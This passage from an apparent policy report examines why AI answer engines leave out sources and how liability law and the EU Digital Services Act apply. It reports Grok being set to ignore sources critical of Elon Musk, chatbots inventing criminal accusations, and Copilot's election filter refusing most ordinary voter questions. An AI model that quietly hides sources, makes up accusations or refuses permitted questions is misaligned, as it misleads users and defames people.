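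Google's filter on AI Overviews is even less visible, because Google doesn't announce when it withholds one. The clearest sign of such a restriction is the jump in overviews on Covid searches between 2024 and 2025. In a smaller case that is easier to trace, Google removed the overviews for two questions about the normal range of liver blood tests in January 2026, after the Guardian reported that the overviews could mislead seriously ill people into thinking they were healthy. Slightly different wordings of the questions still brought up an overview.

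Withholding an AI overview does less harm than omitting information from one, because users who get no overview still see the ordinary search results. Grok's users got an answer that seemed complete, so they had no reason to look further.

### Do legal removals carry over?

When a court or regulator gets a page removed from search results, the page probably disappears from Google's AI overviews too, because they share the search index. Other answer engines have their own indexes and exclusion lists, so someone has to apply the removal to each of them separately.

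The EU's ban on Russian state outlets such as RT is a test because it is public and applies in every member state. Stanusch and colleagues cite a 2024 report by their organisation, AI Forensics, which found that ChatGPT's search was linking to banned Russian media. Developers can also apply the ban before training, as Tilde did when it dropped sanctioned sites from its training data. A company that wants to apply the ban fully has to do this and also block the sites in search, because a search tool can find sites that were left out of training, and blocking a site in search doesn't remove what the model already learned from it.

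Privacy requests are harder to handle in AI models than in search engines. Google can meet a right-to-be-forgotten request by delisting particular links, but a model's weights contain no links to remove, so a company may use a cruder method, such as blocking a person's name. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* reported that OpenAI apparently did this after Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority, made a request under EU privacy law. OpenAI told the Times only that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy.

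A name filter removes far more than a delisting does. If ChatGPT blocked a vet's name to hide an old conviction, users would also lose every other answer that named the vet, such as one giving the clinic's address or a warning about a weedkiller.

### The case for filtering

Answer engines without filters would repeat many falsehoods, including some that people plant for them. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, the Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get into AI training data rather than to reach readers. An audit of ten leading chatbots found that they repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers.

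The auditors asked about false stories that the network was known to have spread, so that figure measures what happens when someone raises one of them, not how often chatbots repeat propaganda in ordinary use. Few reliable sites may discuss an invented story, which leaves a search tool with little to find besides the network's own pages. Blocking the network's sites should work well in such cases, and users would lose little because the sites contain hardly any original reporting.

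Blocklists do much worse with propaganda in general. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, collected search results on twenty themes of Russian propaganda from Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo in January 2024. Trained readers judged whether each of 2,183 pages supported the theme, and 388 (18%) did. That share would be lower for ordinary searches, because about half of the queries were themselves phrased as propaganda. The researchers then tried to find those 388 pages with a combined list of known propaganda sites and with language models that read the text. The counts below follow from the rates they report:

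| Method | Supporting pages found, of 388 | Other pages wrongly flagged, of 1,795 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of websites | about 137 | about 180 |
| GPT-5-nano | about 295 | about 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | about 268 | about 100 |

The blocklist flagged more pages wrongly than correctly and missed 251 of the pages it was meant to catch. More than two-thirds of the missed pages were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers.

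Reading each page works better than using a blocklist, but it can flag legitimate opinion. One page that the blocklist missed was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz*, which argued that sanctions were failing to hurt Russia and were rebounding on Europe. The readers marked it as supporting a Kremlin theme. It is also a lawful opinion in a respected newspaper, and someone who asks whether sanctions work should be able to find it. Even a perfect detector of Kremlin themes would remove legitimate argument if a company used it as a filter. Tonneau and colleagues stress that a label on one article is not a judgment of its publisher. Their trained readers agreed with each other only moderately, and they disagreed most often about themes that depend on interpretation, such as whether Western media censor important information.

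The argument for filtering health answers is that wrong ones can do harm, as with the liver tests. But the health overviews that Agnoli and colleagues graded lost far more points for omissions than for errors, and a filter that deletes doubtful sentences can't add a missing warning. Withholding the whole overview makes more sense where the ordinary search results are at least as good, as they were in that audit.

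Stanusch and colleagues argue that a strict filter on election questions, applied equally in every language, is safer than almost none. ChatGPT, which had little filtering, told them that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory, though several do. Such errors are common in AI answers generally. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) cites a study in which nearly half of the responses had at least one significant problem and a fifth had major factual errors.

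Noels and colleagues warn that overly restrictive rules on AI could damage freedom of expression. They would rather see many models with different outlooks and more openness about how each one filters, but that helps only people who compare several models.

How much a refusal harms voters depends on what they do next. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) cites an experiment in which conversations with AI increased people's political knowledge, on average, as much as their own internet searches did. If so, Copilot's users lost little when it sent them to Bing, provided they searched there. But the same result weakens the argument for blocking nine questions in ten, since people who asked a chatbot learned just as much.

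## Who is liable for an AI answer and whose speech it is

The law gives companies that run AI answer engines a reason to leave things out. Someone whom an answer falsely calls a criminal can sue the company, but a vet whose warning is left out and a dog owner who needed it have almost no claim against anyone. This imbalance partly explains filters such as ChatGPT's list of blocked names. How much a company leaves out to avoid lawsuits depends on whether judges treat the answer as the company's own words, and on whether liability starts with the answer or only with the first complaint.

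### Section 230 and text the engine writes

American courts would use section 230, the law that protected AOL in *Zeran*, to decide whose words an AI answer contains. The law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider", and it defines a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the material. If Google shows a snippet of a vet's false post, the vet is the provider and Google is immune. If an AI Overview retells the post in new sentences, Google may be a provider too.

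The argument for immunity is that an answer engine rearranges what other people wrote, and courts have long protected companies whose software selects and orders other people's posts. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a client alert from the American law firm Crowell, cites *Force v. Facebook* (2019), in which an appeals court held Facebook immune although its algorithms had suggested Hamas content to users. Collin Walke, a data privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts would keep extending the protection as far as possible. The concern behind *Zeran*, that making companies liable once they are notified of a complaint encourages them to remove content, also applies to answer engines.

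On the other side, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI now writes poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking or digesting content, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. Chris Cox, who co-wrote section 230 as a congressman, also thinks that it doesn't cover chatbots, according to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. The law professor Eugene Volokh answers the argument that chatbots rearrange existing text by noting that people also build sentences from words and patterns they have met before, and that this doesn't excuse them from libel. Baughman, who represents a plaintiff suing Google, cites Volokh in *Defamation by chatbot* (2026) and adds that immunity should not apply when a false claim didn't exist until a chatbot produced it.

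Trial judges in California have begun to treat AI that moderates content differently from AI that helps write it. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a platform that used AI to moderate posts kept its section 230 immunity. In *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), the court refused immunity at an early stage because Meta's AI had allegedly helped write advertisements. Meta later won the case on a point of securities law, according to the law professor Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). In August 2026, Crowell still described it as an open question whether section 230 covers AI summaries. Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a bill to exclude AI from section 230, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. Either side can cite the bill, since Congress would hardly need to exclude AI if the law plainly didn't cover it, but might still want to settle a doubt.

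Liability should depend largely on where the falsehood comes from. If the vet wrongly reports that two dogs died and the engine repeats it, the mistake is the vet's and immunity fits well. If the vet reports that dogs fell ill and the engine writes that they died, the engine has added the harmful part. Such a rule would remove the legal reason for dropping accurate summaries of other people's pages. But companies would find it hard to rely on, because AI Overviews don't always accurately reflect the pages they cite, as Xu and colleagues' audit showed.

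Section 230 immunity also protects companies less when they have to litigate for years to establish it. In August 2026 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a company can't immediately appeal when a judge denies it this immunity. Cope (2026) writes for EFF in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that online services will have to fight long and costly lawsuits as a result.

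### American defamation suits

The first of these suits to reach a judgment was brought by Mark Walters, a radio host, against OpenAI. In 2023, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. The journalist hadn't believed the claim, ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew this output would probably be false.

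Public figures suing for defamation in the United States have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Plaintiffs have therefore built cases on the warnings they gave defendants.

Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, first sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely said he took part in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The case ended in a settlement, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) notes, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI. A defamation claim over one statement thus gave a political campaigner some say over a chatbot's answers in general.

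Starbuck then sued Google over 22 statements from August to October 2025, including invented accusations of rape and an invented shooting. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the suit on 24 July. Delaware courts ask at this stage only whether a claim could possibly succeed. Starbuck had written to Google's legal department twice before the first of the 22 statements, and a refusal to correct a known falsehood can count as evidence of malice. Some of his other evidence is weak. He relies on Google's AI having "admitted" that it was biased by design and had given false statements to 2,843,917 users, but a chatbot has no obvious way of knowing either of these things. Adams declined to disregard those admissions before the parties had exchanged evidence.

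Google argued in its motion that Starbuck had failed to show damage, publication or malice, and assumed for the sake of the motion that AI output can be defamatory. It didn't rely on section 230, so the ruling doesn't resolve the question of immunity.

James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, is suing Google in Illinois over AI Overviews that allegedly said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his amended complaint of 14 October lists more false overviews, the latest from 28 September, sixteen months after Keene first complained. Google hadn't yet replied.

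Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may be the plaintiff most likely to succeed. It sued in March 2025, alleging that Google's AI had invented a lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers told the company that they had cancelled contracts after reading this on Google. If they testify to that, Google will find it hard to argue that nobody believed the text. A local contractor is also probably not a public figure, in which case carelessness would be enough to establish fault. There is no known ruling on the merits.

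Google argued against Keene that its overviews aren't statements of fact because they come with a notice that AI can make mistakes. The judge found that the parties disputed whether the notice had appeared.

The plaintiffs in all these suits complain that the AI made something up. None of the suits involves an engine that accurately repeated the claims on a disputed page, which is the vet's situation.

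### German rulings on AI Overviews and AI Mode

German judges can order a company to stop repeating a false statement without finding it at fault, so plaintiffs there don't have to prove what Google knew. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested searching for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam". The AI overview for that search began with "yes" and described subscription traps and unreachable staff. Google's AI had mixed the publisher up with unrelated companies. On 28 May the regional court, LG München I (2026), barred Google from repeating most of these claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach.

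The court held that the overview was Google's own statement because it had its own structure and conclusions and, above all, contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The judges held that the EU law shielding companies that store other people's content didn't apply. They also declined to extend the leniency that German courts show to search engines, which have to act only on obvious violations that someone has pointed out. They reasoned that nobody could use the web without search engines, but people can manage without overviews, and that Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone.

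Google replied that readers could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that the text was complete in itself and gave readers no reason to verify it, and that the feature would lose much of its purpose if readers had to check it. Finally, they argued that the publisher couldn't sue the linked websites, because those sites had never made the claim, so nobody would be liable if Google weren't.

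The German ruling left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, since the publisher had complained by email and again through Google's form. Foo (2026) reported in June that the company would appeal (*Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*).

The regional court in Aachen applied the same reasoning to AI Mode. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), a search for a doctor's name and the word for "suspension" produced an account of a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment disputes, all of which concerned another professor. Google twice declined to act. The court issued an injunction on 24 September, less than four weeks after a colleague first noticed the text. It remarked that Google would have discovered the error if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. Pfitzer's firm also reports a comparable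 ruling against X over false statements by Grok.

A Berlin court ruled the other way on 1 June, rejecting claims under trademark and unfair competition law on the grounds that users understand AI summaries as drawn from other people's websites, according to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). Grünecker prefers this view and warns that publisher-style liability would encourage excessive moderation. The Berlin judges were deciding whether a summary counted as Google's commercial communication, while the Munich case was about a false accusation, so the rulings conflict less than they seem to. But the courts do disagree about how an ordinary reader sees an overview, and a higher court will probably have to settle that.

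### What an answer may quote

Copyright also limits the words an engine can use. In November 2025, another chamber of the Munich court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, against OpenAI. According to the law professor Förster (2026), the court found that showing song lyrics in ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright. It held OpenAI directly responsible, rather than the user who typed the prompt, because OpenAI determined what its model had memorised. PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) reports that the court dismissed a further claim that ChatGPT had wrongly attributed altered lyrics to their authors.

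Copyright protects wording and not facts, so an engine that wants to avoid copyright claims should retell a page in new words. The Munich ruling on overviews gives it a reason not to, since an engine is more likely to be liable for sentences it writes itself. For the vet's post, a short quotation with the vet's name attached would probably satisfy both courts, but leaving the post out also satisfies them and takes less effort.

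### Whether a court could order an engine to include a page

If the vet sued in the United States to get the post into the answer, the company would argue that choosing sources is editorial judgment, which the First Amendment protects from government interference, including by courts.

The closest precedent is *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014). Eight New Yorkers who wrote about democracy in China sued the Chinese search engine because its American results left out their work, allegedly in line with the Chinese government's wishes. Federal judge Jesse Furman dismissed the case, reasoning that a search engine that ranks or excludes political material is like a newspaper editor choosing what to print, and that a court can't overrule the choice even if the motive is censorship. He also noted that dissatisfied users could easily switch to another search engine, but users who don't notice an omission have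 no reason to switch because of it.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how large platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. The majority added that compiling and arranging other people's posts is expressive, and that a state can't change the mix to suit its own idea of balance. Justice Amy Coney Barrett was less sure about AI and, as Crowell recounts, asked whether an algorithm that decides for itself what counts as "hateful" is still carrying out a human editorial choice.

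*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) took that doubt further. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output. Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, but accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the point in that case. The Munich judges similarly gave Google's freedom of expression little weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and no person held it.

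If First Amendment protection depends on a human choice, the most deliberate omissions are the best protected. A person decided to make Grok ignore sources critical of Elon Musk, much as an editor decides what to publish, so that omission would have a strong defence. The defence is weaker when a page drops out by chance in retrieval, because nobody chose to leave it out. Even if that defence failed, the vet would still need a law that entitles the post to a place in the answer.

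Companies also run a risk by claiming both protections, since they would call the answer their own speech under the First Amendment and other people's speech under section 230. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, relied on *Moody* to reason that if recommendations are TikTok's own expression, section 230 doesn't cover them. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, because section 230 was meant to protect services that make editorial choices about other people's posts, and many judges have read it that way.

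The dog owner might have better prospects than the vet. Conway also let Garcia's product liability claims proceed, and someone whose dog died could argue that an answer without the warning was a defective product. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) suggests that this would be difficult. In that case, the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on its encyclopedia. If a court accepted the argument, leaving out a warning would expose the answer engine's provider to liability.

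### What each liability rule predicts

The inequality p × L > b shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose again that an illegal item costs the company 10,000 and one source is worth 0.01 to it. Suppose also that an item has a 0.2% chance of being illegal, rising to 5% once somebody complains. The last row of the table assumes that one complainant in ten sues and the company spends 2,000 on its defence.

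| Rule | Expected cost of carrying the item before a complaint | After a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 20 | 500 |
| Liability after notice | 0 | 500 |
| Immunity, quick dismissal | 0 | 0 |
| Immunity, slow dismissal | 0 | 200 |

Under strict liability, the company should drop the item before anyone objects, which harms even pages that nobody has noticed. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts this for Germany, where answer engines would stop naming businesses that are easy to confuse with others. Manic gives no measurements, and the one known outcome is evidence against the prediction. By the time of the Munich judgment, Google's overview still named the publisher but included a warning not to confuse it with the dubious company. Google attributed the change to machine learning. An answer engine can therefore correct a statement.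 The inequality leaves out this option because it describes a host, which can only keep or remove a post. German law is also milder than the first row, because damages, unlike orders to stop, generally require fault.

A rule that makes companies liable once they are notified of a complaint would probably lead them to remove whatever people complain about without looking closely. The false copyright notices against Press Gazette are good evidence for this, and ChatGPT's name filter fits the same pattern.

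The defamation cases seem to contradict it. Google refused the doctor in Aachen twice, and Keene and Starbuck allege that false statements continued long after they complained. But successful complaints don't become lawsuits, so court records include only complaints that failed. It may also be harder to stop a model from repeating a claim than to delete a link.

Judges in Munich and Aachen expect companies to check complaints rather than simply comply with them, and an AI system can make such checks cheap. Under the inequality, however, low cost alone does not make checking worthwhile. Even a free check that wrongly clears an illegal statement once in 100,000 cases leaves a risk of 0.1, ten times what the source is worth. The company would check only if the source were hard to replace or users would notice its absence.

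If search engines are immune from liability, we would expect them to remove few pages for legal reasons and to leave false statements up. The best evidence comes from intellectual property claims, which section 230 doesn't cover. An American search engine can ignore a complaint that a page is defamatory, but it risks damages if it ignores a copyright notice. People who want to bury criticism have responded by disguising their complaints as copyright claims. Google's index is the same in both cases, so the difference in law probably explains much of why they use this tactic.

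Nobody appears to have compared AI answers under different liability rules, although the German rulings make such a comparison possible. Anyone who has saved Google's overviews for a fixed list of company names since before May 2026, in Germany and in a country without such a ruling, could check whether German overviews now name fewer companies.

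## What the Digital Services Act requires of answer engines

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, requires the largest services to examine and reduce the harm they may do to society as a whole, which could include steadily leaving out lawful sources. Lawsuits over AI answers, by contrast, concern single statements about a person or a company. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE), the law's strictest class for search. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties.

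The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox the same day. By the law firm Slaughter and May's count (2026), this brought the number of services under the strictest rules to 28. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service among them. Google Search and Microsoft's Bing were already on the list, so the AI summaries on their results pages fall under the same duties. Smaller answer engines such as Perplexity don't have these duties unless they pass 45 million monthly users in the EU and the Commission designates them.

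### Whether a written answer is a search result

Article 3(j) of the DSA (Council of the EU, 2022) defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns "results in any format" in which they can find what they asked about. In a statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission said ChatGPT is "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine" because it answers questions partly by searching the web.

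The words "any format" best support this reading. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the designation defensible because the definition doesn't require a search engine to return a list of links and many people use chatbots to search. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued the same in February, noting that the Commission put substance over form when it interpreted the word "provider" in its decision fining the social network X €120 million.

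The term "intermediary service" is harder to apply to answer engines. The DSA recognises three kinds, which transmit information that their users provide, cache it, or store it at the users' request. Search engines never fitted this scheme well, because a site owner doesn't ask Google to store a page. Mast notes that chatbots fit it even less, since they also generate their own text. A post on Verfassungsblog treats ChatGPT as a service that stores its users' feedback, but this doesn't account for the web pages, which come from people who may never have used ChatGPT.

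In early September the Commission had still not published its full decision, only a short statement that does not resolve this problem. OpenAI could challenge the designation in court, but its prospects look poor. Its own transparency reports have treated ChatGPT as a search engine since 2024, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Amazon contested its designation as a very large platform, but the EU's General Court upheld it, Agence Europe reported.

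The Commission could also have classified ChatGPT as an online platform, the class that covers social media and marketplaces, because users can build and share custom versions of the chatbot. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that this would have given OpenAI the legal protection that companies get when they host other people's content. That danger seems smaller than the article suggests, because Article 6 protects a host only for information that a user provided, so it would not cover a false sentence that ChatGPT wrote itself. The Munich judges denied Google this protection for its overviews for much the same reason.

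### Chats that don't search the web

OpenAI's count of users covers only people who use ChatGPT's search. Many conversations don't use the web, and the Commission doesn't seem to have separated them from search in its decision. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare the case to that of Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messaging. According to The Next Web, the duties should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but they may not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for.

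Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, fears that emotional dependency on chatbots will fall outside the strictest rules. The boundary between searching and not searching also matters for missing sources. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT often cites nothing even with search switched on. If OpenAI's duties began only when a search starts, the decision not to search would not be reviewed, even though it excludes every web page.

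There is a good argument for reading the duties more broadly. Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess risks from the design and functioning of its service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think these may include the chat function. The software that decides whether to search is even more clearly part of the search engine.

The EU's AI Act probably won't help. Mast hopes that it will deal with risks in the model while the DSA deals with the service people use. But Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Politico that the AI Act's guidance for general-purpose models focuses more on "so-called existential risks" than on fundamental rights.

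### Risk assessment, mitigation and audit

OpenAI will have to assess the systemic risks of ChatGPT every year, and again before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They include illegal content and harm to minors, elections, public security and fundamental rights. Article 34(1)(b) includes media pluralism among the fundamental rights, so Vermeulen and Lemoine conclude that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects the visibility of publishers.

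OpenAI has little guidance on how to measure this. It could borrow from outside audits and report how concentrated its referrals to news sites are, as Zhou and colleagues did, or how often it searches only in English when the question is in Chinese. These measures wouldn't cover the vet, whose blog probably doesn't count as media. The vet's freedom of expression and the dog owner's freedom of information do count, but one missing post isn't a systemic risk. OpenAI would have something to report only if there were a pattern, such as answers about product safety that regularly lack warnings.

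Article 35 then requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found, and to consider how those measures affect fundamental rights. An answer engine could search in the user's own language, cite more sources or tell users when a filter has removed something. The company chooses which measures to take, though, and a measure against one risk can increase another. For example, Copilot's election filter was meant to stop propaganda, but it also blocked many ordinary questions from voters.

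Article 37 requires a yearly audit by an independent firm, at the company's expense. If the auditor finds faults, the company has a month to explain what it will change or why it will change nothing. It must also publish the risk assessment and the audit within three months of receiving the auditor's report, but may remove confidential parts. Google Search and the other services in the first group came under these duties in August 2023 and published their first reports in November 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI would publish its first reports around April 2028.

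Without waiting for the reports, the Commission can demand documents, access to databases and algorithms, and explanations of how they work. An official could therefore find out why ChatGPT dropped a page, even though the page's owner has no right to know. The Commission can also impose temporary measures where there is a risk of serious damage.

### AlgorithmWatch's request for Google's data

Article 40 gives outside researchers access to data. Paragraph 12 covers data that is publicly accessible on a service's interface, which researchers at non-profit organisations can request without official vetting. Civil society groups including AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, used it to ask several social networks for a daily overview of the most viral posts in each EU country. The companies decide whether to accept, but a refusal can lead to a legal challenge.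 Researchers can get less data about ChatGPT this way, because each answer normally goes to one person and there is no public feed to collect.

Paragraph 4 covers internal data. A researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA, and must show that the project concerns a systemic risk and is independent of commercial interests, and that the data will be safe. The coordinator in the country where the company has its European base (Ireland, for Google) makes the final decision. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if handing them over would expose trade secrets or security weaknesses.

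AlgorithmWatch filed one of the first of these requests in late October 2025, in the week the rules took effect. In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, it says it wanted data from Google on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the AI Overview. The request went first to the German coordinator. AlgorithmWatch had already filed a request about chatbots and the European elections on 17 February 2024, the day the rules were supposed to start, but the EU needed another 20 months to get the procedure working, and by then the elections were long over.

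Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was already using its vetted access to study whether overviews draw clicks away from news sites. There are no known results yet.

The figures would be useful because Google has never published the data behind its claim that total clicks to websites are stable. They wouldn't show which pages the overviews leave out. To find that out, researchers would need to know, for a fixed list of questions, which pages the system retrieved, which it used in the answer, and whether a filter removed any of the rest. Jiang and colleagues had to reconstruct part of this record for ChatGPT from its traffic with the browser. From January 2027, vetted researchers can ask OpenAI for it, though the company is likely to object that its ranking and filters are trade secrets.

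AlgorithmWatch has also joined a formal complaint that an alliance of media and digital organisations filed in September 2025 with the Federal Network Agency, the German coordinator, alleging that AI Overviews break the DSA (Brooker, 2025, *German media groups file complaint against Google AI Overviews*). The alliance included the German Journalists' Association and associations of newspaper publishers, according to heise online's *AI summaries*. That month AlgorithmWatch still got overviews that named Olaf Scholz as chancellor, months after he had left office.

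Overviews on political searches had become less common in AlgorithmWatch's October tests. The group thinks the complaint may be the reason but accepts there could be another. Google said it had assessed the risks of the feature, as the law requires. Oliver Marsh, AlgorithmWatch's head of technical research, called the details of that assessment "mysterious".

### Who has a right to reasons

Article 17, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires "providers of hosting services" to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when they remove or demote something, but only if a user of the service provided the information. This includes demotion without the user's knowledge, known as shadow banning. Article 20 adds a right to complain to the company itself, but only if it is an online platform, and requires human review of decisions made by software. Users have at least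 six months to complain and can also turn to a certified body outside the courts.

If YouTube removed a video in which a vet warned about a weedkiller, it would have to give the vet reasons and a way to appeal, but Google Search or ChatGPT could drop the vet's blog post without offering either. Article 17 covers hosting services, which store content at a user's request, whereas search engines copy pages on their own initiative. The vet could argue that letting OpenAI's search crawler in through robots.txt amounts to asking OpenAI to store the post, but this argument is weak because permission to fetch a page isn't a request to keep it.

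Designating ChatGPT as a platform wouldn't have changed this either. People whose custom chatbots OpenAI removed would have gained the right to complain, but site owners would not, because they provide nothing to ChatGPT. Both articles protect people whose own information a company restricts, so the dog owner, who only missed someone else's information, has no claim under either.

Some weaker duties apply to every intermediary service, including search engines. A company must describe in its terms any restrictions it imposes on what users provide, and it must not apply them in an arbitrary or discriminatory way. It must also publish a yearly report on its content moderation. But the DSA defines content moderation as action against information "provided by recipients of the service", so a company could argue that web pages dropped from AI answers don't belong in the report. AI Forensics' *Governing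 AI Search* concludes that both the DSA and the AI Act have shortcomings in dealing with AI search.

An older EU law, the Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019, partly fills the gap. It requires search engines to publish the main factors that determine ranking. If a search engine delists a website, or changes its ranking in a specific case, because a third party complained, it must also let the business behind the site inspect the complaint. Only sites that offer goods or services to consumers qualify, so a vet clinic would have this right but a private blogger wouldn't.

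In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing these rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, on the grounds that the DSA has made large parts of them redundant (Göhsl, *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Dutch government set out its concerns in the *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus* (Rijksoverheid, 2026). The repeal was still in the compromise text of 21 May 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The 2019 rules remain in force until the Parliament and the Council adopt the repeal.

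The Commission's reason for the repeal holds for marketplaces and app stores, which are hosting services and must explain restrictions to their sellers under the DSA. It doesn't hold for search, because Articles 17 and 20 contain no equivalent of the right to inspect a complaint. If the repeal goes through unchanged, a business that loses its place in Google's results because of a false complaint will no longer have any EU right to see it. Lawmakers will have to reopen the text anyway, because the Digital Markets Act takes its definition of a search engine from the 2019 rules being repealed.

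### One missing post, cause by cause

Suppose the vet runs a clinic in Germany. The post about the weedkiller used to turn up in ChatGPT's answers and in AI Overviews, and now it doesn't. The vet should first ask the same questions some twenty times, because a page can drop out of a single answer by chance. If the post stays away, these are the possible causes and remedies:

| Why the post is missing | How the vet could find out | What the vet can do |
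|---|---|---|
| A robots.txt or CDN setting turns the crawler away | Check the file and the CDN's dashboard | Change the setting |
| Google delisted it after a copyright notice | Search Console or Lumen | Send a counter-notice; inspect the notice under the 2019 rules |
| A court or authority ordered the removal | The company may have to tell the vet | Contest the order |
| Someone asked for delisting on privacy grounds | Search for the person's name | No right to a hearing before Google decides |
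| The company's own filter removes it | Repeated tests, with and without the product's name | No right to reasons or appeal |
| The engine retrieves or prefers other pages | Repeated tests | Improve the page; no legal remedy |
| ChatGPT answers without searching | The answers have no links | None |

The vet is in the best position when the problem is the vet's own fault. A CDN that blocks training crawlers may also block Google's, and changing one setting fixes this once the crawlers return.

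After a copyright notice to Google, the vet can see who complained and object, though this may take weeks. The same holds for AI Overviews, which rely on Google's index. ChatGPT has its own index, and a removal there may follow a complaint that never reached Lumen. The 2019 rules should still give the vet a right to see the complaint if ChatGPT counts as a search engine under them. Göhsl doubts that it does when its answers cite no sources. However, the 2019 definition is nearly the same as the DSA's, including the words "any format", so the Commission's reasoning about ChatGPT should also apply under the 2019 rules.

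It is less clear whether Google must inform the vet when it acts on an order from a court or authority. Under Article 9(5) of the DSA, any intermediary service that carries out an order against illegal content must inform "the recipient of the service concerned", give reasons and explain the options for redress. A recipient is anyone who uses the service, including "for the purposes of seeking information or making it accessible". The vet could claim to use Google to make the post accessible. But the DSA also says the person to inform is the one who "provided the content", and the vet never provided it to Google. No court seems to have settled the question.

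A right to reasons would matter most in the case of the filter, because somebody at the company made a decision about this kind of page and could explain it. The vet can complain to the German coordinator only that OpenAI or Google broke the DSA, and leaving out one post doesn't break it. The vet would have to show that the company had failed to assess or reduce a wider risk. The vet doesn't have the evidence for that, and AlgorithmWatch has been trying to obtain it since 2025.

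An explanation would help little when a page is left out simply because retrieval favoured others. OpenAI could truthfully reply that its system had ranked 23 other pages higher that day. A duty to explain every such choice would cover almost the whole web for every question, so it makes sense to require explanations only for pages removed because of a rule, a list or a complaint.

### Britain, Germany and the United States

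Britain gives site owners one right that the DSA lacks. Its Online Safety Act of 2023 requires search services to reduce the risk that users encounter illegal content and that children encounter harmful content, and Ofcom treats chatbots that search more than one website as search services. If a service removes or demotes a British website's content to meet these duties, the person responsible for the site must be able to complain to the service. This rule covers removals by an overcautious safety filter, but probably not removals by a filter that protects the company against defamation claims.

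German media law specifically protects journalism. Under the Interstate Media Treaty of 2020, search engines and similar services with more than a million monthly users in Germany must publish the main criteria by which they select and present content. They may not systematically disadvantage journalistic sites without an objective reason, and affected publishers can complain to the media regulator. However, the treaty doesn't cover services that merge other people's journalism into a single product, as AI answer engines arguably do. The vet's blog would probably not qualify as journalism in any case.

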